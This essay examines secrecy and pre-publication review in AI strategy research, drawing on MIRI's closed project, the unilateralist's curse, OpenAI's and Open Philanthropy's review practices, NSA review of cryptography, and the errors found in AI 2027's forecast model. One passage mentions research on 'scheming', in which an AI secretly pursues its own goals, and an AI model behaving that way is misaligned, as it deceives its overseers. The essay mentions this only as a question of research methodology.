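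This comparison is weak evidence that open research works better than secret research. The secret project was a long shot from the beginning, and the comparison favours published work because other researchers can't build on ideas they have never seen. MIRI also never ran an open version of the project, so nobody knows how one would have done.

The failure itself is very weak evidence about secrecy. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an open version of the project would have had a 5% chance of success, and that secrecy either doubled this to 10% or halved it to 2.5%. The project then had a 90% chance of failing if secrecy helped and a 97.5% chance if it hurt. Someone who began with even odds between the two should, after the failure, put the chance that secrecy hurt at

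0.975 / (0.975 + 0.90) ≈ 52%

It would take a long series of similar projects, some open and some closed, to settle the matter this way.

Knowing why the project failed would be more informative. If the theory was flawed, outside critics might have found the flaw sooner. If MIRI carried out the work badly, visitors and collaborators might have helped. If the problem was too hard, openness would probably have made no difference, and secrecy may have saved MIRI from spending time explaining a dead end. Soares didn't know which explanation was right, and outsiders can't investigate because the research is still mostly private. The pandemic makes the cause even harder to identify. Many of MIRI's researchers moved to rural areas in 2020, where some felt that they worked faster and changed course more readily. MIRI described giving up on the project as the biggest of those changes.

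Outsiders also can't tell whether the policy prevented any harm. MIRI's notes might contain an idea that would have helped companies build AGI sooner, even though the project failed at alignment. But AI has since advanced mainly through deep learning, the approach MIRI was trying to replace. By Soares's reasoning, MIRI's ideas are therefore less likely to have helped those companies much, though he could not have known this in 2018.

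## Letting peers, funders or officials review work before release

Under MIRI's policy, researchers usually judged whether their own work was safe to release. Most authors do the same, though they want credit for their work and, as Partnership on AI points out, rarely have training in assessing risks. Pre-publication review gives some or all of the decision to someone else. A reviewer may notice a danger the author missed, or reassure an author who would otherwise keep harmless work private. Review can also correct a problem that arises even when every author is competent and well-meaning.

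### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a group of people who can each do something alone, such as publish a discovery. They all want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the value of publishing with some error. If publishing would do harm, most of them will probably see this and hold back, but one person who overrates its value can publish anyway. The larger the group, the more likely it contains such a person. The winner of an auction tends to overpay for a similar reason, because the highest estimate wins and is probably too high.

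A small model shows the size of the effect. Suppose a paper has a true value *V*, where anything above zero is worth publishing. Each judge sees *V* plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and approves the paper if the result is above zero. If *V* is −1, the paper is harmful, and a judge approves it only when the error is greater than 1, which has a probability *p* of about 16%. If any of *N* judges may publish alone, the chance that the paper appears is

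1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With five judges, the chance is 58%. If they decide by majority vote instead, at least three must make the same mistake, and the chance falls to 3%.

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. Suppose *V* is +1, so the paper is good and each judge has an 84% chance of approving it. If any of the five can block it, the chance that it is published is only 42%, because all of them must approve. Bostrom and his co-authors treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give United Nations Security Council vetoes as an example. Conjecture's rule for releasing private projects had this weakness, because everyone on the project had to agree.

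These figures apply only if the judges' errors are independent, which they won't be if the judges have read the same books and work for the same people. If half of the variance in each judge's error comes from something all five share, a majority approves the harmful paper 11% of the time instead of 3%.

| Rule for five judges | Harmful paper appears, independent errors | Harmful paper appears, half shared | Good paper appears, independent errors | Good paper appears, half shared |
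|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may publish | 58% | 41% | Over 99% | 99% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 11% | 97% | 89% |
| Any one may veto | Under 1% | 1% | 42% | 59% |

If the judges share their errors completely, the harmful paper gets published 16% of the time under every rule, because five people who always agree are no better than one. A shared bias is worse. If all five overrate the hazard by one unit, the good paper looks worthless to them on average, and a majority approves it only half the time. Adding reviewers with the same bias doesn't raise that rate.

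Authors can also correct for the curse without consulting anyone, by publishing only when the work seems good by a wide margin. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how wide the margin should be if the true values of papers are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If two people could publish a paper, each should do so only if they estimate its value at above 0.54, and the threshold rises to 1 if four people could. With a threshold of 1, at least one of the four would release the harmful paper about 9% of the time, instead of 50%. The good paper would still appear 94% of the time, since each person has a separate chance to recognise it. But an author who was the only person able to publish would suppress half of such good papers by following the same rule.

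So an author needs to know how many others could release the same thing. Probably hundreds of people could release the invented memo's thesis, that a short lead in AI could be decisive. Only the author could release its list of officials, so the curse doesn't apply to the list, though it may still be dangerous and the author may still misjudge it. The curse is therefore worst for information that is not very rare, which an author also has less power to contain.

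The hydrogen bomb shows how little one person's restraint can achieve. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and decided to publish it because they thought nuclear secrecy was keeping the public out of nuclear policy. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), a court at first blocked the article, even though the article drew on public sources. The court lifted the order after a newspaper published similar information.

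### Conforming too much

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation would become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. They could do this by voting, by following an existing institution, or by guessing how a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would reduce the risk that the harmful paper is released from 58% to 16%.

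They concede that following the principle might not have led to better outcomes in the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so a vote would have kept them secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend people who act alone.

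One answer is that people remember the mavericks who turned out to be right. Another is that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. I think the best answer, also in the original paper, is that the curse makes groups more likely to act, but other pressures, such as deference to authority, may make them less likely to. If those pressures are already strong, more conformity makes things worse.

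AI strategy research happens in both kinds of setting. Anyone can post a worrying idea on a public forum within minutes, so the curse is a real danger there. Inside a company with several layers of approval, the curse is probably a much smaller problem than the vetoes.

Choosing the voters is difficult too. If only people who could publish the work get a vote, the result leans towards release, because anyone who thought the question too dangerous never did the research. In the memo's case, the people most worried about an arms race may have avoided calculating how large a decisive lead would be.

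### Asking several colleagues

Under one proposal, researchers would agree on a list of sensitive topics, and anyone writing about them would ask at least five peers at different organisations whether to publish. This is partly meant to get more work published. Authors seem to err on the side of not publishing when nobody knows how to treat a possible information hazard, and a clear procedure would give them a way to stop worrying.

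The proposal doesn't specify what happens when the five reviewers disagree. If the author withholds a paper whenever one reviewer objects, more than half of the good papers stay private in the model above. A majority vote would do much better. The reviewers should probably also give their verdicts before they talk to each other, since a persuasive first speaker can lead the others into the same mistake.

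Choosing reviewers from different organisations makes their reviews only somewhat more independent. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which researchers and funders often work in the same few buildings and have friends and partners at each other's organisations. Reviewers with different employers may still have learned about AI risk from the same people, so a Cold War historian might contribute more than another AI researcher would.

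Peers are usually good at judging whether an argument is right, but they may be less good at imagining what a hostile government or a general would do with it. The author can ignore their advice, though someone who publishes against the advice of five colleagues will have to justify that choice if the paper causes harm. Consulting peers also increases the number of people who could release the work. If an author alone had a 16% chance of publishing a harmful paper, adding five reviewers who each had the same independent chance of publishing it would raise the chance of release to 65%. Reviewers therefore have to agree in advance that they are only advising.

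Partnership on AI suggests a more formal version, in which an organisation keeps a pool of experts and picks a suitable group for each case. The pool might include security specialists, social scientists, people from affected communities and science fiction writers, who are practised at imagining how technology goes wrong. It would have a wider range of knowledge than an author's friends. Nondisclosure agreements would reduce the danger of adding readers and reassure companies that rivals won't hear about their work. Somebody would have to pay for the pool, however, and Whittlestone and Ovadya say the field still has to work out who should manage and fund such decisions.

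Review also takes time. Partnership on AI warns that researchers may avoid a cumbersome process, and recommends identifying low-risk work quickly so that reviewers can focus on the rest. Convergence Analysis's test could do this for strategy papers, and most would pass in a few minutes.

### Review boards and company reviewers

A company, unlike a peer, can require review before release. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, recommends that AI companies set up Catastrophic Risk Review Boards with members from their safety and security teams. Researchers would fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before the company decided whether to publish a finding or share a model. The company would store findings in private, time-stamped repositories so it could decide later who should have access.

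Wasil and colleagues designed their proposal for technical research, but their account of the risks covers strategy better than Shevlane and Dafoe's, which sets structural risks aside. Wasil and colleagues include the danger that publication makes a race closer or more intense, so a board that used their categories would at least ask whether publishing the memo could do that.

They also argue that a company should lean towards withholding work when it is uncertain, because it can still release the work later. But a forecast can lose value if its release is delayed. Board members also have a reason to be too cautious, because they could be blamed for a harmful release, while nobody is likely to notice the good that an unpublished paper would have done. Partnership on AI lists this incentive for caution among those that distort review, along with the opposite pressure from researchers who need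 publications for their careers.

Accounts of company review at OpenAI describe reviewers concerned with the company's image. A former employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, and few were about whether it was right. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

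Such a process can mislead readers even if every published paper is sound. Suppose researchers write equal numbers of optimistic and pessimistic papers of the same quality, and reviewers approve 90% of the optimistic ones and 50% of the pessimistic ones. At these invented rates, 64% of the published papers would be optimistic. A government that relied on the published papers would get a more optimistic picture than the researchers had, and it couldn't correct for this without knowing what the reviewers had rejected.

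Several reviewers with separate concerns can also block good work without anyone intending it. If three departments each have a veto, and each independently approves 84% of good papers, only about 60% get through. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, gave a related reason for leaving in 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he explains that OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its output from different angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was disbanding his team and moving its staff elsewhere.

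These accounts come from people who had left, and some are anonymous, so they may be more critical than the average employee's. But they agree with what other former staff have said about publishing policy research at OpenAI. The former employee who described the apparatus also said it affects which projects people start, because there is little point in working for months on something reviewers won't clear. If so, a count of rejected papers would understate the review's effect.

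An employer has more power over a strategy researcher than any other reviewer, because it can forbid publication and also decides the researcher's salary and next project. Company staff may know a great deal about AI, but a communications department has no special ability to judge whether a paper will start an arms race. It will sometimes block dangerous work, but only because the work would also embarrass the company.

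### Review by funders

Open Philanthropy had experts review its long AI reports extensively. People who followed this work recall that its investigations generally took more than a year and ended with a slow round of expert comments. For Joe Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, the foundation published every review whose writer allowed it, along with Carlsmith's replies. The published reviewers included Leopold Aschenbrenner, Nate Soares, several academic philosophers and two anonymous reviewers. An academic economist also reviewed the report but didn't want the review made public. The foundation later paid for 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, to give their own estimates.

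This was mainly a test of whether the argument was right, so it doesn't replace a check for hazards. It did solve one problem with private comments, since readers could see each reviewer's objections and probabilities next to the author's answers. Reviewers who know their comments will be published have a reason to be careful, but perhaps also to be less blunt. Letting them choose anonymity or privacy, as the foundation did, is a sensible way to keep blunt reviewers involved.

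Thorough review can delay a report. Tom Davidson's report for the foundation, on how quickly AI might go from useful to transformative, had its basic model and argument by December 2021. Davidson spent about a year adding features, collecting comments and checking the results, and the report came out two months after ChatGPT. Someone who worked on the model says the report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT's release. The delay is more likely to have come from review than from the foundation waiting until it was respectable to predict fast AI progress. The foundation's reviews are usually long, and a person familiar with the team denied that it had waited for that reason.

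People may also suspect that a funder will reward only criticism it finds comfortable. One critic complained that Open Philanthropy's contest for essays challenging its views gave all its prizes to entries arguing that AI was further off or less dangerous than the foundation believed. The critic wondered whether superforecasters had also sensed which kind of disagreement was welcome. Someone replied that this was implausible because the superforecasters' predictions were too far from the foundation's. In 2022 they expected the largest AI training runs of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra's report had publicly predicted a billion-dollar run in 2025. The reply is fairly convincing about the superforecasters' motives. But their forecasts also show that independence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since these reviewers were independent of the foundation and more wrong than it was.

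Funders can also make review a condition of a grant. In 1980 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) did this for Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption method. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) quotes the terms. Adleman had to tell NSF about any results that might need classification, then wait up to 60 days for it to review them before he published.

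The deadline is a good idea, because without one a reviewer can block a paper by never replying. But the clause also required a grantee whose results turned out to be classified to help secure all the related notes and papers. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the same terms for Ronald Rivest, another inventor of RSA, and negotiated different wording before it accepted his grant in 1981.

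A strategy funder could copy the deadline without the secrecy. But a grantee may find it hard to treat a funder's comments as optional when the next grant depends on the same people. The funder may also have its own plans for influencing governments and dislike a paper that complicates them. It would therefore be better for funders to pay outside reviewers than to review the work themselves.

### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

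NSF had added the clause because the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign governments' codes and protects American ones, had reviewed Adleman's and Rivest's proposals and decided that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security. Relations between the agency and academic cryptographers were already bad. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, had warned the organisers of a conference that its cryptography papers might break arms export law. The government had also issued a secrecy order forbidding George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to disclose his encryption device, and had withdrawn the order only after protests.

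To find a compromise, the American Council on Education set up a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, together with the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it couldn't assess how much secrecy was necessary. It recommended a trial in which authors could send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return each paper promptly and explain any requested changes as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the head of the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or comply.

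According to Wallerstein, the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982. It thought two had implications for national security, and in both cases everyone involved was satisfied with the solution. The National Research Council found the system still running in 1996. The NSA had asked for only a few changes, and the system did not seem to have discouraged academic research in any lasting way. Davida, the only member of the group to vote against the plan, had feared it would lead to compulsory review, but it had not done so after some 15 years.

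The NSA's voluntary review system has the best record of protecting researchers of any review system discussed here. It is less clear whether it protected secrets. The researchers most willing to send their papers to the NSA were probably not the ones it had most reason to worry about. The agency feared that a "blockbuster" paper, reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* concludes that the voluntary system had failed and calls for legislation.

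Wallerstein also explains why the system might not work in other fields. Cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the subject because it used cryptography itself, and few papers caused it trouble. But the agency wasn't a neutral judge. Strong public encryption made foreign messages harder for it to read but also protected American banks and businesses from fraud, so secrecy that helped the NSA could make the country less safe.

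### The request of December 2026

AI has brought the NSA back into arguments about publishing cryptography. On 2 December 2026 the agency announced that leading AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that the agency considered the threat significant, but not yet immediate and widespread. The agency urged organisations to move to newer encryption standards.

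The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, that the companies limit such work to small, defined teams that coordinated closely with the agency. Either request would go well beyond the 1980s arrangement, in which the NSA commented on finished papers.

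In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported these promptly, consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings, and that they were not publishing their methods. They did not announce a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

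The companies let officials review what they published, but not whether they did the research. Their argument has some support, because two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. This is weaker evidence about adversaries, whose models may not be as good. The companies also have a commercial interest in continuing the research. The NSA could benefit from a weakness that nobody else knew about, although its public advice to upgrade makes that motive less likely here.

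Official review was useful in this case because the officials could act on the problem. They could tell everyone to change their encryption, and large companies brought their plans forward. An official who reviews a strategy paper may also be able to act on it, but that can be what worries the author. If someone in government reads the memo to decide whether "nine months" is too dangerous for officials to see, an official has already seen it. The reviewer might also be on the list of people to persuade, or work for an agency whose policy the memo criticises. A retired official would be a better choice because they would have enough experience to predict how a ministry would react, but no authority to start a race.

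## Whether a closed circle of readers catches the errors

Authors who choose their own readers expect better comments from them, but critics suspect that such readers miss errors in assumptions the whole group shares. Cotra's draft isn't a good test of either view, because she let anyone read it. A better test is a forecast whose authors collected an unusual number of private comments before publishing it, and then received comments from strangers.

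### The readers of AI 2027

The forecast is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, released in April 2025. In it, an American company builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. In the ending that the authors thought more likely, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Supplements on the website explain the accompanying forecasts, including one about when AI will outdo a company's best programmers.

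Eli Lifland, one of the authors, told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he wrote a first draft in early 2024. The authors then revised it for more than a year. The website's front page credits feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. AI Futures Project's *About Us* puts the number of reviewers in the hundreds and thanks about 80 by name. Those named include Cotra, Joe Carlsmith, Miles Brundage and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but also the economist Anton Korinek and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about current AI. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the website, recalled dozens of revisions and a stream of comments in Google Docs, many about technical disagreements. He said he had never seen a big writing project ask for so much feedback.

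Very little of this attention went to the timelines model, the simulation behind the forecast about programmers. One of the authors later said that they had sent its write-up to everyone who received the later drafts of the story, but that almost none of them seemed to have looked at it. The authors also asked a few professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch to review the timelines forecast, but they mainly wanted estimates of the model's inputs and didn't specifically ask whether its structure made sense.

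### A curve that reaches infinity

The model's simpler version starts from the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. If an AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour, it succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person an hour. AI Futures Project started the simulation at 15 minutes, assumed the horizon was doubling every four and a half months, and calculated when it would be long enough for a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply.

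In 45% of the simulated futures, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 a pseudonymous physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what this implies. The time needed for an endless series of doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

In many of the simulation's runs, the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts. A Reddit user tried starting the horizon at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. That put the AI about 36 doublings behind, which would take more than 13 years to make up at a steady pace, but the simulation still gave even odds of a superhuman coder by 2035, and its most likely date was in the middle of 2026. Peter Johnson, another outside reader, had raised the same problem with the authors before titotal's critique appeared. He pointed out that the runs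 with an infinite horizon made up such a large share of the total that they largely determined the median.

The model also assumed that AI would speed up AI research, from 1.1 times the unaided rate at the start to about 8.5 times once superhuman coders arrived. When titotal ran this part backwards, it implied that research in 2022 had gone at about 0.6 times the unaided rate, which would mean AI tools were slowing it down. This was caused by a bug in how the code interpolated between the two rates. Halfway to a superhuman coder, it took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the amounts above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87.

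Other problems were in the presentation. The forecasters' preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", began by fitting a curve to AI scores on a set of research tasks, but the simulation used their own estimates instead of the fitted result. (At first titotal accused the forecasters of leaving these estimates out of the write-up, then found them there and apologised.) A graph on the website didn't come from the model, and it gave one AI a horizon of 30 minutes when the correct figure was 15.

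| Problem | What a reader needed to find it | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| The starting horizon hardly matters | One sentence of the write-up and some school algebra | Johnson, a Reddit user and titotal |
| AI slows down research in the past | The code, run backwards | titotal |
| The simulation doesn't use the fitted curve | The code, or two charts compared side by side | titotal |
| The graph has a wrong data point | METR's report | titotal |
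| The graph's curve uses the wrong formula | The code that drew it | The authors, months later |

Outside critics missed the full explanation for the last item too. titotal noticed that the doublings on the graph sped up by much more than the 15% in the caption, and wondered whether the curve included help from AI. The authors later found that they had applied the 15% to the wrong quantity.

### What the authors accepted

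The authors had offered to pay for corrections, and gave Johnson and titotal $500 each. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025, reports that the corrections and a few of the authors' own improvements moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 in the simpler version with Lifland's inputs. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Fixing the research-speed bug alone accounted for nine months of the shift in the median.

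The authors also added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuition, published a corrected graph, and clarified several passages. According to a note now on the website, 2027 was their single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later.

They rejected the central objection, that they had no good reason to expect each doubling to be faster than the last. They argued that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so the trend must eventually speed up if anyone is to build such an AI. They now thought they should have given this speed-up more than a 45% chance. On the 15-nanosecond test, they answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This is a reasonable defence of the general idea, but the published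 simulation didn't make that adjustment, and Lifland had conceded to Johnson that the model's behaviour at very low starting points was probably wrong.

The critics found real mistakes, but they don't show that AI 2027 was too pessimistic about how much time is left, because a forecast can be roughly right even if its code has a bug. Lifland told Filan that Kokotajlo, the lead author, had moved his median for AGI from 2028 to 2030, but that recent progress might already justify somewhat earlier dates than those in the team's last official update.

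### Did the private readers miss the errors or never look?

The author who described the review said that none of the private readers had raised titotal's criticisms. If that recollection is right, the authors didn't overrule anyone on these points. But when someone asked Habryka whether the reviewers had discussed the model's insensitivity to its starting point, he said he didn't know and would have to go through the comments on about ten versions.

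The most plausible explanation is that hardly anyone checked. A reader who knew how to add up a geometric series could have found the infinite horizon from the write-up alone, and needed no unusual opinions about AI to do so. The chance that at least one of *n* readers notices an error is

1 − (1 − *rq*)ⁿ

where *r* is the chance that a given reader studies the relevant part and *q* is the chance that someone who studies it sees the error. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people receive a draft, 2% of them study the model, and each of those has a 30% chance of noticing. The error then comes to light 45% of the time. Five people who agree to check the model, and are no better at spotting errors, find it 83% of the time. A long list of reviewers therefore says little about any particular page. Marcus, for example, said that he had read only a little of the draft, although AI Futures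 Project had sent him the whole website.

Public readers rarely looked closely either. By the authors' own count, which titotal quotes, almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and only a handful reported serious problems with the model. *The practical value of flawed models* describes an outside reader who looked briefly at the published code. This reader distrusted the accelerating curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but missed how strange it was and many of the other problems. In contrast, titotal wrote a critique almost as long as the write-up itself and made about a dozen new graphs. Publication helped because, among so many visitors, a few were willing to do this much unpaid work. An author who keeps a draft private would probably have to ask, and perhaps pay, someone to do it.

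Like-mindedness may still have mattered where the model depended on judgement. The FutureSearch forecasters much preferred the "benchmarks and gaps" method to the simpler one, and the authors agreed with them. But titotal thought it was worse in many ways, because it added more guesses without more evidence. The disagreement comes partly from training. As a physicist, titotal wanted a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a good record against past data before anyone made decisions with it. The authors thought an imperfect model combined with intuition was better than intuition alone. A private reader who already agreed with the authors on this could have seen every guess in the model and not objected.

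Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger whom the website thanks for his feedback, was one private reader who later weighed the public criticism. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, he welcomed the substance of the critique but thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. That might be sound judgement or an insider's tolerance for loose models, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

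The story provides some evidence that private readers catch errors. Its authors had put perhaps twenty times as much effort into it as into the timelines model, and private readers had gone through it draft by draft. After publication, one author was surprised that so much of the best criticism concerned the model instead. We would expect this if the private readers had already caught the story's worst mistakes. But it is also easier to prove that code has a bug than that a story about 2028 is implausible, and another commenter suggested that the timelines attracted criticism because they were central to the headline claim.

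Private readers can also catch errors earlier than public critics, provided that they look at the right part early enough. Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 before publication. The authors considered moving the story a year later but decided that it would take too much work and wouldn't change the implications. Lifland told Filan that they wrote the timelines forecast relatively late and used it mainly to explain their reasoning. If a reader had found the bug in the last month before publication, the authors could have corrected the supplement but probably wouldn't have changed the date in the title. The public critics came after the story had reached a very large audience.

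### What Wei Dai found in the private documents

A shared assumption is harder to detect than a bug because people in the group have no reason to mention it. The closest thing to direct evidence about AI strategy comes from Wei Dai in 2019. After writing that he had heard about private strategy discussions, he got access to some of the documents and noticed something that worried him.

All the documents he saw seemed to assume that a developer could make AGI both safe and competitive with a reasonable investment in safety. On that assumption, governments and companies mainly need to prevent a race to the bottom, in which some developers skimp on safety to get ahead. But technical researchers were discussing the possibility that no feasible investment would be enough. In that case, the world might eventually need to stop, limit or slow the development of AI, which would take far more cooperation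 than getting everyone to spend a bit more on safety.

If Wei Dai was right, the governance researchers could not have fixed the problem by commenting on each other's work, however carefully they did it. They could have improved every proposal for preventing a race to the bottom without asking whether anyone could win that race safely.

One person who replied had the same impression of governance researchers who weren't closely involved in technical work, with Bostrom as an exception. This person suggested convincing the technical researchers at the main organisations and asking them to pass the message on. Wei Dai doubted that this would work. He knew of someone who had left a safety organisation partly because its approach seemed hopeless. Another researcher had told him privately that they had little idea how their work would eventually contribute to safe AI but, as far as he knew, had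 never written this publicly. He expected governance researchers to dismiss the few people who did speak up as outliers.

Someone else strongly disagreed with his account, but dropped the argument because they thought they couldn't settle it without discussing particular people. Privacy can therefore keep people from resolving an argument about private research.

Another respondent suggested that a governance researcher might know about the pessimistic view and still work on milder measures, because they were more likely to happen and would build credibility with officials. The respondent based this on estimates of about a 10% chance of transformative general AI within 20 years, a 6% chance of one that resists correction, and only a 5% chance of the extreme cooperation Wei Dai wanted. The respondent wanted more people to work on the extreme case, but was happy for a sizeable share of the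 field to carry on as before.

Wei Dai's evidence is thin. He called his sample small but "at least somewhat representative", and didn't say how many documents he had read. Someone else chose the documents he saw, and nobody outside could check his reading. He didn't compare them with public governance papers from the same period, which may have assumed the same thing. If they did, the assumption came from the division between governance and technical researchers, and publishing the documents would have helped only if technical researchers had read them.

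Still, one reader from outside the group noticed the assumption after reading only a few documents. That is some reason to invite at least one person from a neighbouring field, even if they know less about the topic than the other readers. Wei Dai's own remedy was also private, a closed forum where people from both groups could state their doubts frankly, since the technical researchers weren't stating them in public either.

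### An insular field

Transformer's article on the field's close ties makes a more general version of the complaint about like-minded readers, which is that insiders can mistake groupthink for truth. It reports that Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. (Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, so the critic belongs to the circle it describes.)

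The article gives two examples of errors outsiders might catch. Researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models keep rediscovering old methods. Another group of researchers compared work on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with experiments 50 years ago on whether apes could learn language. They worried that a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected dangerous AI would read too much into ambiguous behaviour, as the ape researchers had. Both examples are about technical work, and neither measures how many errors insiders miss.

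There are good reasons for the insularity as well. Marius Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Academic review in computer science is also often poor, and overworked reviewers increasingly delegate it to ChatGPT, so it wouldn't obviously catch more mistakes than a careful group of friends.

In an earlier discussion of why safety researchers rarely submit work to academic conferences, an independent researcher argued that the field could reach outsiders without formal review. He or she writes blog posts for neuroscientists in their own vocabulary, emails some of them for comments before publication, and thinks far more of them know the work than would have read a journal paper. Someone who writes for both journals and forums replied that few people are so energetic. This second writer also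 thought that reviewers would quickly demolish some of the field's output because it repeats existing work or isn't fully thought through, and that having to satisfy reviewers makes an author think more clearly.

AI 2027 partly supports both sides of this argument. Its most thorough critic, titotal, came from another discipline and rejected the field's style of forecasting, as one would expect if the field were insular. But titotal posted the critique on the field's own forums, Lifland checked it for factual errors beforehand, and the authors paid titotal for it. A community closed to criticism probably wouldn't have done that. The community was less successful at finding such a critic before publication. One commenter suggested that authors seeking a lot of publicity should first have to persuade a panel of experts, including critics of short timelines, to vouch for the work's rigour.

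### Comparing private and public comments

The AI 2027 team could learn more from the comments it already has. Someone could list the serious criticisms that appeared after publication, search the old drafts for each one, and record whether a private reader had raised it and how the team responded. This would test the recollection that nobody had mentioned titotal's points. It would also show whether private readers found errors that the public never saw because the team had fixed them. Any comparison between private and public readers that omits those errors would understate what the private readers caught.

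A comparison on the same unrevised draft would be better, because it would also allow an estimate of how many errors both groups missed. If private readers find *a* errors, outside readers find *b*, and *m* of these are the same, the total is roughly

*ab* / *m*

Suppose private readers find 12 errors, outsiders find 10, and four appear on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30 errors, and the two groups together have found 18 of them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in a second. The estimate is too low if some errors are much easier to see than others, since both groups will tend to find the easy ones.

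To tell whether insiders miss errors because they share assumptions or because they read carelessly, an experimenter would have to control how closely people read. One way is to plant some errors in a section, then pay insiders and outsiders with similar technical skills to spend the same number of hours on it. If insiders find as many bugs as outsiders but fewer doubtful premises, the critics of closed circles are right about why those circles fail. If the difference disappears once everyone has to read the section, authors can keep their circles and assign the work better. But nobody would show a truly hazardous draft to outsiders for an experiment, so the results would come from harmless papers. The people who can be trusted with dangerous papers may be fewer and more alike.

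## Whether restricted research changes decisions

JD Vance, the US vice-president, read the story AI 2027, although its timelines model contained errors. Some strategy researchers would rather choose such influential readers themselves, because they think a small number of people in governments, AI companies and foundations will make most of the important decisions about AI and can be briefed privately. Others think that research nobody can cite persuades few people, and that authors can't know in advance who needs their work.

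The head of a foundation can approve a grant after reading a private memo, but an official who wants a new law has to win over colleagues. Suppose, with invented figures, that three colleagues must all agree, and that each independently has a 50% chance of agreeing on the official's word alone and an 80% chance after reading the analysis. The official then succeeds about 13% of the time if the analysis can't be shared and 51% of the time if it can. A researcher could get the same result by briefing all three colleagues privately, but would have to know who they were and get the meetings.

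### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's beliefs

The fullest public argument about private influence concerns Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Cotra's forecast. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky argued in 2025 that two mistaken beliefs had controlled the foundation's funding before ChatGPT. One was that AGI was probably at least 30 years away, and the other was that AI had at most a 10% chance of ruining humanity's future. He invited people with better information to correct him.

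One person responded by recalling a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom the foundation worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted that the audience keep this to themselves. They feared that if they spoke openly, others would conclude that AI was important enough to get involved in, but not that it was very risky. The respondent thought such confidentiality did a lot to shape what the foundation believed and what it signalled to others.

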